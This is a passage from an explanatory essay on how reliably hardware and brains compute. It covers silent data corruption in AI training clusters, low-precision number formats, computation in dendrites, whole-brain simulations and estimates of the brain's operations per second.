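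Error-correcting memory removes nearly all of these errors by storing extra bits. For example, 16 bits can be arranged in a square of four rows and four columns, with an extra bit for each row and column that records whether its number of 1s is odd. If one of the 16 bits flips, one row and one column no longer match their records, and the wrong bit is where they cross. Real memories use codes that need proportionally fewer extra bits, typically 8 for every 64. Dixit and colleagues cite a thousandfold improvement, which would give the 16,384 chips about 51 days between failures.

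Many of the circuits that do calculations have no such protection. A defective one can return a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Dixit and colleagues investigated a case at Facebook, now Meta, after files had gone missing from a database. The program calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped any file of size 0. One processor core always calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1^52 right. The machine's logs showed no fault. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data.

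*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported similar trouble at Google, with a few such "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite having passed the manufacturer's tests, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. Half of these give a wrong result within 51 days of checking; for defective AI chips, the figure is 45 days. For one widely used type of server, Google found only 12 per cent of the defective machines before putting them to work.

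By these figures, a cluster of 10,000 AI chips would contain about ten that corrupt data, and together they would produce a wrong result every four or five days. This is a rough estimate, but *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini language models, gives a close one, that silent corruption would affect training every week or two.

Errors of this kind violate the assumption in most fault-tolerance theorems that parts err independently. The core that miscalculated 1.1^53 would make the same mistake again, so running the calculation on it three times and taking the majority answer would not catch the error. Repetition helps if a different core does the second run. Safety-critical systems duplicate or triplicate their hardware for this reason, but Mitra and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of energy, time and chip area in ordinary computers.

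### Failures in large training runs

Training a large language model is a hard test of hardware reliability because the usual method needs thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations, to work at the same time. If one fails, they all return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and repeat the work done since.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and hardware failures caused 78 per cent of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions in another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware failures again accounted for 78 per cent, and faulty GPU memory was the most common cause. The third run in the table is the training of the company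 Reflection's first openly available model, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Training run | GPUs | Days | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,384 | 54 | 419 | 0.47 |
| Later job (Meta) | about 32,000 | about 74 | 678 | 0.29 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 6,144 | 20.2 | 103 | 0.83 |

The length of the later Meta job is an estimate from its reported rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server. The figure for Beam leaves out 1.7 days when the cluster did other work.

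A single GPU is fairly reliable. At the rate seen in Llama 3's training, it would interrupt a job about once in six years, even if software faults are counted. But newer chips are not always more reliable. A production study cited in *Leto* (2026) found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. The H100 had 2.4 times as much memory, which would not fully explain the increase.

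Frequent checkpoints limit the damage from failures. Reflection saved Beam every 250 steps. After a failure, training typically took 9.7 minutes to resume and most of another hour to return to full speed. Over the whole run, 77 per cent of the time went to lasting progress, and the rest was lost to failures and other events. In the final stretch, after several fixes, the figure was 92 per cent.

A machine that trains a network in the usual way does get worse as it grows, because it works only if all its parts do. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Since a restart takes 10 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time would be left for training. They therefore divided the GPUs into groups of thousands, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanges results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its group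 stops. Reorganising the work in this way largely removed the limit, raising the share of time spent training to 80 per cent, and smaller tests showed no significant loss of quality.

Silent corruption causes few of the interruptions that engineers can explain. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults or silent corruption to just seven servers. These counts exclude unnoticed errors. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective GPUs from a ByteDance cluster, reports that standard tests miss more than 60 per cent of such devices.

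Google looks for hidden errors by repeating calculations. While training Gemini 2.5, it repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps because the results looked suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that 6 per cent of these had genuine hardware errors, or about 15 in 100,000 of all steps. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe a chip that also checks itself during normal work. It uses otherwise idle circuits to repeat a random sample of its neighbours' calculations. These checks have exposed defective chips that passed every other test.

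### How much precision networks need

A computer stores a number with a fractional part as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent determines how large or small the number can be, and the fraction determines how finely it can vary. Shorter formats leave fewer bits for both.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap to the next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
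| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (common version) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google introduced BF16 because it found that neural networks need range more than precision. Shorter numbers also make chips faster. For example, Google's Ironwood chip can do twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16.

An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore gives each block of 16 numbers a shared multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.02, a weight of 0.093 corresponds to 4.65 on the FP4 scale. The nearest available value is 4, so the network uses 0.08, an error of 14 per cent.

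Networks tolerate errors of this size well. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). Its prediction error stayed close to that of an equivalent model trained in FP8. Accuracy was comparable on most tests and slightly lower on programming, possibly by chance. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several 4-bit methods on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The models recovered their accuracy only if some layers were kept at a higher precision.

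Training is particularly sensitive to rounding because it makes many tiny changes to the weights. Suppose a BF16 weight equals 1 and each of 1,000 steps should add 0.001. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds each sum back to 1 and the weight never moves. One remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in FP32 and add the changes there, as Reflection did for Beam. Another is to round at random. If the computer rounds up with a probability of 0.128 and down otherwise, this noise lets the weight move by the right amount on average.

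### Small errors everywhere and large errors in one place

One wrong bit can still badly disrupt a network that tolerates coarse rounding. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.1 in BF16 changes the number by about half a per cent, but flipping the first exponent bit changes it to 3.4 × 10^37. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced one case of silent corruption to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The brain's signals do not have this particular weakness, because no spike represents a vastly larger quantity than the others.

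*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes experiments on machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. Most models fine-tuned on these machines performed about as well as those fine-tuned on a healthy one. On some machines, however, the prediction error suddenly jumped, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

Engineers can often repair the damage if they catch it quickly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that recomputing the latest step after a suspicious change worked well. But the size of a disturbance does not reliably predict its harm. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later changes and leave lasting damage.

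### Noise in training and on analog chips

Designers of neural networks have also added noise on purpose. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, which randomly silences each inner unit with a probability of one half for each training example. Because any of the other units may be silenced, each unit has to learn something useful by itself, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, an ordinary network made 160 mistakes, and one trained with both inner units and some of the pixels silenced made about 110.

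Dropout silences units about as often as many rodent synapses fail, but engineers turn it off once training ends, whereas synapses keep failing. A network can benefit from noise while it learns and still perform worse with noise afterwards.

How much noise in the weights matters depends on what the network has learned. Suppose a unit adds 1,000 inputs that each contribute 1, and every weight is off by a random 10 per cent. The total is 1,000 with a typical error of 3.2, or 0.3 per cent. If each input instead contributes 1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 32 away from zero, and the same error of 3.2 is 10 per cent of it. Training with noisy weights favours solutions in which many inputs agree, because solutions that depend on exact values score badly.

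Analog chips that calculate in their memory store each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory element. A voltage across the element drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents on a shared wire add up. With voltages of 0.2 and 0.3 volts and conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, the wire carries 2 + 6 = 8 microamperes, the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. But the conductances are never exact. If they are 10.5 and 19 microsiemens instead, the wire carries 7.8 microamperes. No later stage can restore the correct value as a logic gate would, because 7.8 is also a valid result.

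Researchers try to make networks robust enough for this hardware. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains transformers, the type of network used in language models, with simulated chip noise. It also uses the network's attention, which determines which pieces of the input influence each other, to guide training.

The way a model generates text also affects how well it tolerates noise. Most language models write one token at a time and cannot revise it, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the text. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, which lets it postpone uncertain choices until it has more context. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that noisy weights degrade diffusion models more gradually. The advantage comes from postponing choices, not from noise averaging out between rounds.

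There is still much less evidence on analog computing than on 4-bit arithmetic. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reviews earlier tests on language models, which had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### Wrong answers from sound hardware

A chip can carry out every operation correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the network it runs may compute the wrong function. For example, a single threshold neuron with two inputs cannot compute XOR, which requires it to fire only when exactly one input is active. Each weight must reach the threshold by itself, and the threshold must be above 0 so that the neuron stays silent without input. But the two weights then add up to at least twice the threshold, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are active. Any choice of weights and threshold therefore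 gets at least one of the four input combinations wrong every time, even on hardware that makes no errors.

Larger networks can compute XOR, but their answers still depend on what they have learned. A language model that has learned a false statement from its training text can repeat it even on hardware that makes no errors, and a majority vote among three identical copies may well produce the same false statement. Many language models also choose each token partly at random by design, so their answers vary even when the logic gates work correctly.

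Reliable gates are a clear advantage in long calculations where every step has to be exact, but coarse and noisy parts can often do nearly as well on tasks that a network learns from examples. The precision of neurons or chips is therefore a poor guide to what a brain can do or how far to trust a machine's answers.

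## Recordings and simulations of what neurons compute

The dendrites of a neuron in the cerebral cortex process groups of inputs separately before the cell body combines the results, so one cell can compute functions that no single threshold neuron can. An artificial network that closely predicts the spikes of one such cell may need several hundred simple units. A cortical neuron is therefore not a single logic gate, and the first step of the four-step argument fails. But neuroscientists do not know how much of this complexity the brain uses, so the finding does not show how far machines are from matching people.

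### How a branch adds up its inputs

A threshold neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. Neuroscientists used to picture dendrites similarly, as cables that carry signals passively to the cell body and weaken those from far away. According to *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites and artificial intelligence, the dendrites of pyramidal cells can also turn their inputs into voltage signals larger than the sum of those inputs.

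Even a passive dendrite doesn't simply add its inputs. Current flows into a dendrite at an excitatory synapse because the voltage is lower inside the cell than outside. As neighbouring synapses raise the voltage inside, this difference shrinks and each further synapse contributes less. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013), in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, showed that this saturation can enable a neuron to compute functions that a threshold neuron can't.

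For example, suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch, and C and D on another. Each branch passes on at most 1 unit, even if both its inputs are active, and the cell fires if it receives 2. It then fires for A with C or for B with D, but not for A with B or for C with D. A threshold neuron cannot do this. The weights of A and C would have to add up to at least the threshold, as would those of B and D, so all four would add up to at least twice the threshold. But the weights of A and B would have to add up to less than the threshold, as would those of C and D, so the same four would add up to less than twice the threshold.

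Other branches amplify their inputs, mainly through NMDA receptors. These channels open only if they have bound the transmitter glutamate and the voltage around them is already raised. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use an equation for this block that gives the following values.

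| Voltage inside the dendrite | Share of the channel's full conductance |
|---|---|
| −75 millivolts (rest) | 1% |
| −40 millivolts | 14% |
| −20 millivolts | 43% |
| 0 millivolts | 78% |

Current through the open channels raises the voltage, which unblocks more channels. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, this feedback produces an NMDA spike. According to *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011), an NMDA spike is 40 to 50 millivolts in size and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, far longer than an ordinary spike. It stays close to the active synapses because the channels cannot open without glutamate.

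Suppose 20 synapses active together on one branch trigger an NMDA spike. If 40 synapses are active, 20 on each of two branches, the cell body receives two large signals. If the 40 are spread over ten branches, four on each, no NMDA spike occurs. A threshold neuron with equal weights would respond the same way in both cases.

In slices of rat cortex, Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller found that two inputs to the same thin dendritic branch could produce much more than the sum of their separate effects, while inputs to different branches roughly added up. They described the result in *Computational Subunits in Thin Dendrites of Pyramidal Cells* (2004).

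Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Mel had already proposed a simple description of such a cell in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003). They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus in detail and activated dozens of synapses in different arrangements. A short formula with two layers predicted the cell's average firing rate, but not the time of each spike. In the first layer, each of several dozen thin branches adds up its inputs, and its output rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as the total grows. In the second layer, the cell body adds up the branches' outputs and applies a threshold. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* puts it, an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron.

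### Exclusive OR in a single cell

A single threshold neuron cannot compute exclusive OR (XOR), because if either input alone makes it fire, both together do so too. Three threshold neurons in two layers can compute it. One computes OR, another computes AND, and the third fires if the OR neuron is active and the AND neuron is not. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, many computer scientists blamed the slump in neural network research that lasted until the 1980s on a 1969 proof that single-layer networks cannot compute XOR.

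Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a signal that could let a single dendrite compute XOR. In brain slices from epilepsy and tumour patients, they placed one pipette on the cell body of a pyramidal cell and another on one of its dendrites. When they injected current into the dendrite, it often produced its own series of brief spikes. A calcium channel blocker stopped these spikes but a sodium channel blocker did not, so they differ from the sodium spikes that a neuron sends down its axon.

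These calcium spikes are unusual because they are largest when the current is just strong enough to trigger them, and more current makes them smaller. In 12 dendrites, their size fell roughly exponentially as the current rose above the threshold, with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. At twice the threshold current, a spike would therefore have only about 8 per cent of its full size (e^(−1/0.39)). If each of two inputs just reaches the threshold, either one alone produces a full spike but both together produce almost none, which is the pattern of XOR.

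Gidon and colleagues then tested this pattern in a computer model of the cell. They gave it two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of the dendrite. Each group alone set off a calcium spike, but both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the spike, because inhibition brought the total input back towards the level that produces the largest spikes.

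The recordings only partly support the XOR claim. The experimenters injected current through a pipette rather than activating two separate groups of synapses. In 20 of 37 cells, the calcium spikes stayed in the dendrite and didn't make the cell fire. In the proposed scheme, the dendrite computes XOR while the cell body computes OR, so the neuron's output need not be XOR. However, in 4 of the 12 cells where repeated calcium spikes reached the cell body, injecting more current into the dendrite reduced firing, which cannot happen in a threshold neuron with a positive weight.

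Li and colleagues simulated three human neurons to test whether the whole cell could produce XOR. Either of two input pathways alone made the cell body fire, but both together silenced it. The combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage that kept it from producing separate spikes, and this state spread to the cell body. When they repeated the simulations with different random input times, 18 to 20 of every 20 runs gave the full XOR pattern.

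The effect needed sustained input. If all the synapses of a pathway were active at the same instant, XOR failed because the voltage fell back too quickly. The effect also depended on input strength. With 140 active synapses, the cell fired if each received 10 spikes a second, but fell silent at 40. A pathway that counts as "on" at one strength can therefore give the opposite result at another. Li and colleagues describe the behaviour as "XOR-like" and do not claim that the neuron is a digital gate. They built the shrinking calcium spike from Gidon and colleagues into their equations, so the simulation shows what the known dendritic signal could do to a whole cell. Nobody has yet observed the complete effect in a living cell.

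Matthew Larkum, who led the human recordings, said in an ECN Berlin news item that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they operate when the whole brain is active. Poirazi, who worked on the model, already knew that two dendrites together could compute XOR. She asked in Quanta Magazine why a neuron that can do this would need more complicated parts.

### An artificial network that imitates a neuron

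XOR is a single function of two inputs, but a pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses and may respond differently to each order in which they become active. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of a neuron's computation by finding how large an artificial network must be to predict its spikes.

The first test used a simple simulated neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The neuron had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. The artificial network received the spikes at all 100 synapses over the previous 80 milliseconds and predicted whether the neuron would fire in the current millisecond. A network with a single inner unit did this almost perfectly.

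Beniaguev and colleagues then turned to a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. The model reproduces the shape of the dendritic tree and includes 12 types of ion channel. They fed it random input and trained artificial networks on the results. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, did not fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which detects the same patterns at every moment of the input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in all. The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

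The network explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell body's voltage. For predicting spikes, it scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it ranks a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one about 99 times in 100.

A network with this score can still make errors, because spikes are rare. The network scored slightly higher for the simple neuron, at 0.997. For that neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues set the network to raise a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without a spike. That is about two false alarms a second, roughly as many as the neuron's real spikes. Some of these may be real spikes that the network placed a millisecond too early or too late.

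Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated cell, a network with one inner layer of 128 units predicted the cell's spikes equally well. Without these receptors, the far end of the dendritic tree had almost no influence on when the cell fired.

A separate test on one branch with nine synapses shows what the receptors add. A network with only four inner units was enough to model the branch. One unit responded to activity that moved along the branch towards the cell body, and another to activity at the tip followed by a precisely timed input near the cell body. So the order of the inputs affects the cell's response even when their number stays the same.

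Beniaguev and colleagues compared one computer model with another. Their detailed model was based on recordings from real cells, but the artificial network was never tested on the spikes of a living neuron. Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, predicted the spikes of real layer 5 pyramidal cells while injecting noisy current into the cell body and the main dendrite. They concluded that a model with only two compartments, one for the cell body and one for that dendrite, could predict the spike times. The two results are compatible because injected current bypasses the synapses, where the NMDA receptors are.

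### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

Human pyramidal cells seem harder to imitate than rat ones. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) review a test of this in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. Artificial networks of different depths had to predict the output of detailed models of cells from layers 2 and 3. At each depth, the networks did worse on the human cells, so a human cell needed a deeper network to reach the same accuracy.

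Size probably explains part of the difference. Tore and colleagues report an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres in human cells from these layers and 5.5 in rodent cells. In the models that Shapira and colleagues review, about 25 parts of a human cell can produce NMDA spikes independently at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

A factor of two per cell is small compared with the difference in the number of cells. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly 500 times as many as the rat cortex, which has about 30 million. More complex neurons may contribute to human abilities, but these figures aren't evidence that they are the main reason people can do more than rats. The advantage also may not hold throughout the cortex, since Gidon and colleagues mention evidence that the dendrites of layer 5 neurons are less excitable in humans than in rodents.

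### How far behind this puts machines

The units in most artificial networks closely resemble the threshold neuron. Each computes a weighted sum and applies a simple curve to it. If matching one cortical neuron takes hundreds of such units, a machine with as many units as the brain has neurons is hundreds of times too small to match the brain. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre in Jerusalem where Beniaguev and his colleagues worked, equates one cell with 600 to 900 point neurons, which are units without dendrites. At 900 units for each of its 16 billion neurons, the human cortex would be equivalent to an artificial network of about 14 trillion units.

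In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single*, St Jules (2021) similarly concluded that people who ignore this result would probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Quanta Magazine that the whole effort to get "smart cognition out of dumb neurons" might be mistaken.

The structure of a neuron may give it a further advantage. In the artificial network that imitates a neuron, only the first layer corresponds to synapses that can change as the animal learns. The other layers represent the cell's fixed shape and ion channels. Evolution has in effect already set these layers, so the animal has to learn only the input weights. Designers of artificial networks who do not know the evolved design must either train all the layers or search for a good design themselves.

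This argument assumes that a machine has to reproduce everything a neuron does, but simulating a device in full can take far more computation than doing its job. For example, the circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers in a processor can have about 900 transistors. A program that calculates the state of every transistor at 1,000 moments during the addition makes 900,000 calculations to reproduce a single sum. The circuit's voltages follow complicated curves, but someone who wants only the sum can ignore them.

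The same may be true of neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network on random input, so it had to learn how the cell responds to many patterns that may never occur in a living brain. They also call the size of their network an upper bound, because another search might find a smaller one that does equally well. Even this network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (2022) also uses artificial networks in place of detailed neurons, and reports that they reproduced the amplifying effect of NMDA receptors.

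Some evidence suggests that networks of simple units can produce the same results as cortical neurons in a different way. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) compares squirrel monkeys' brain recordings with artificial networks trained to recognise speech. Although the networks had not been trained to imitate neurons, the activity of their middle layers predicted the monkeys' spikes in time steps as short as 20 milliseconds. The predictions accounted for essentially all the predictable variation at some recording sites, but less at others. Each prediction used a whole layer of units, so the result doesn't show that one unit can replace one neuron. It also provides little evidence about finer timing.

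Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, suggest an experiment that could show whether the brain uses the extra abilities of its neurons. Researchers would train animals to recognise combinations of stimuli while recording the same neurons over many days. For instance, an animal might get a reward for A with C and for B with D, but not for A with D or B with C. No threshold neuron that receives the four stimuli as separate inputs can separate the rewarded pairs from the others.

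If some neurons came to respond only to the rewarded pairs, the animal must have learned the distinction, but earlier neurons in the circuit might have computed it. The researchers would therefore also have to look at individual branches. Bicknell and Häusser predict that in the lower dendrites, a rewarded pair would produce strong calcium signals in a few branches, while an unrewarded pair would produce weaker signals in many.

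A decisive version would also prevent NMDA spikes in these neurons while keeping their average firing rate the same. If the animal could still recognise single stimuli but not the pairs, its brain would need the computation inside dendrites. If its performance did not change, a simpler unit could replace the neuron, at least in this task. Drugs that block NMDA receptors also impair learning and change the strength of many synapses, so the experimenters would have to block the spikes only in the trained cells, and only after training. Whatever the outcome, a machine might solve the same task in another way, so the result would mainly be evidence about how detailed a copy of the brain has to be.

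### Timing, chemistry and the kind of signal

The brain may also compute in ways that a count of spikes and synapses leaves out. Glia, the cells that support neurons, respond to neurotransmitters and may send signals back. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how large groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can process the same input differently in an alert animal and a drowsy one. Some neurons also influence each other directly through gap junctions, channels that connect two cells. It is unclear how much these mechanisms contribute to thinking, but a copy of the brain without them might behave differently from the original.

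In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued that neural signals are neither digital nor analog, and that the brain therefore computes in a way of its own. A digital computer works on strings of separate symbols, such as 0s and 1s. Spikes are all-or-none, but what usually matters is their rate and timing, which vary continuously. An analog computer works on continuous quantities, whereas a train of spikes consists of separate events.

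One way to turn spikes into digits is to divide time into steps and write 1 for each step with a spike and 0 for each step without one. The digits then depend on the length of the step. If spikes come at 1, 4 and 9 milliseconds, steps of 1 millisecond give ten digits, three of them 1s, while steps of 5 milliseconds give two 1s and don't show that the first step contained two spikes. On a chip, a clock fixes the length of the step, but no clock in the brain is known to fix the right length for all neurons.

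If Piccinini and Bahar are right, it is a mistake to treat the brain as a digital computer with faulty gates, but their view implies no limit on machines. A digital computer can store spike times to any precision that is meaningful given the brain's own noise, and every simulation of spiking neurons does something like this.

### A simulated piece of cortex

Recordings from living animals have not shown how much of neurons' variability comes from failing synapses, because no one can record all of a neuron's inputs. A simulation avoids this problem, since the programmer controls every input and every source of noise. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a small piece of the cortex of two-week-old rats. The model contains 31,346 neurons with branching dendrites and about 36 million synapses, each of which can fail to release transmitter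 or release it spontaneously.

Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulation at one moment and then continued it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two versions differed by more than half as much as they do between unrelated runs. Noise from synapses had the greatest effect, far greater than that of noise from ion channels.

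Next they switched off the noise. A single extra spike in one neuron was now enough to make the two versions diverge, though more slowly. A tiny pulse of current to all the neurons also made the versions diverge, although at first it shifted the spikes of only about 108 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The circuit is therefore chaotic, meaning it amplifies very small differences until they affect everything.

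Although the simulated circuit was unpredictable at rest, it could respond reliably to input. Nolte and colleagues gave it spike patterns recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays sensory signals, while an experimenter moved the rat's whiskers. During this input, some neurons repeated their spikes almost perfectly from one trial to the next, to within milliseconds, even though the synapses still failed at random.

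The input from the thalamus did not make the neurons reliable by itself. Its connections made up only 7 per cent of those onto neurons in layer 4, and a smaller share in the deeper layers. When Nolte and colleagues replaced the circuit's own response with recordings of its resting activity, most neurons lost their reliability. So the connections that amplify noise at rest also help to spread a reliable response.

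Reliability depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition, which the researchers changed by adjusting the calcium level. Responses were weak and irregular with too little calcium, while too much made the whole circuit fire in bursts and distinguish poorly between stimuli. The best results came near the boundary between these two states, at a calcium level where the model also resembled living cortex in other ways.

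The model reproduced both precise responses and chaotic resting activity, but the number of spikes varied less from trial to trial than it typically does in a living animal. Nolte and colleagues attribute the missing variability to input from other parts of the brain. If they are right, failing synapses explain only part of what looks like noise in recordings.

Their figure for reliability is also an upper limit, because the thalamus sent exactly the same spikes in every trial. The model left out glia, gap junctions and the neuromodulators within the circuit. Its synapses released at most one vesicle per spike, unlike many human synapses. The simulation tested how precisely cortical tissue can respond, and gave the tissue no task to learn or perform.

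### Simulations of whole brains

Larger simulations have to compromise between the number of neurons and the detail of each one.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of rat cortex (2019) | 31,346 | 36 million | Branching, with ion channels |
| Whole fly brain (2024) | more than 125,000 | 50 million | Single point |
| Whole mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Branching, with ion channels |
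| Human-scale brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point |

The fly model has the best-tested link to behaviour. Philip Shiu and colleagues described it in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024). They took the wiring from a map that other researchers made with electron microscopes, and predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Every model neuron is a leaky unit with a threshold and no dendrites.

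When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model also identified neurons that control how a fly cleans its antennae. These results evidently did not require detailed dendrites, which supports the view that a simple unit can often do a neuron's job. But feeding and grooming depend on fairly short, fixed pathways, and insect neurons differ from human pyramidal cells.

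The fly model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so it cannot show how inhibition reduces ongoing activity. It also leaves out learning, the effects of hunger, and the effects of most chemical signals other than ordinary transmitters. It reproduces several of the fly's reflexes, but not its behaviour as a whole.

The mouse simulation has far more detail. Rin Kuriyama and colleagues presented it in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons and 26 Billion Synapses on the Supercomputer Fugaku* (2025). Fugaku, in Japan, is one of the world's fastest computers, yet it took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of the cortex's activity. At that speed, simulating two years of experience would take about 64 years.

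The model's main achievement was to simulate a whole cortex at this level of detail. It could not learn a maze or find food as a mouse does, because its synapses did not change with experience and it lacked neuromodulators and realistic sensory input. Faster computers would reduce the running time but would not add these features.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University describe the human-scale simulation in *Simulation and Assimilation of the Digital Human Brain* (2024). The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs and took more than a minute to simulate each second of brain activity. It has as many neurons as a human brain but only about 560 synapses per neuron, while a typical real neuron has 1,000 or more.

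The model's overall activity closely matched the signals in a person's brain scans. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model's parameters to fit such scans. A scan also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, and very different patterns of spikes can give the same average. The model also responded to input in a visual task, but having 86 billion neurons did not by itself give it language, reasoning or a person's memories.

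## Estimates of the brain's operations, parallelism and speed

Researchers estimate the brain's processing power by working out how much arithmetic a computer would need to perform the same tasks, because neurons don't do arithmetic that could be counted directly. The most detailed estimate is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, and a single AI chip now has a peak rate of nearly 5 × 10^15. The brain's processing power is therefore finite but not low, and by most estimates large computers already exceed it.

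The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right program. He wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

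### Counting spikes at synapses

The most common method of estimating the brain's operations per second multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes arrive at each, and by the number of operations needed to imitate the effect of one spike. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. He also adds the operations needed to determine whether each neuron fires.

| Quantity | Low | High |
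|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total for synapses (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Total for firing decisions (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^17 |

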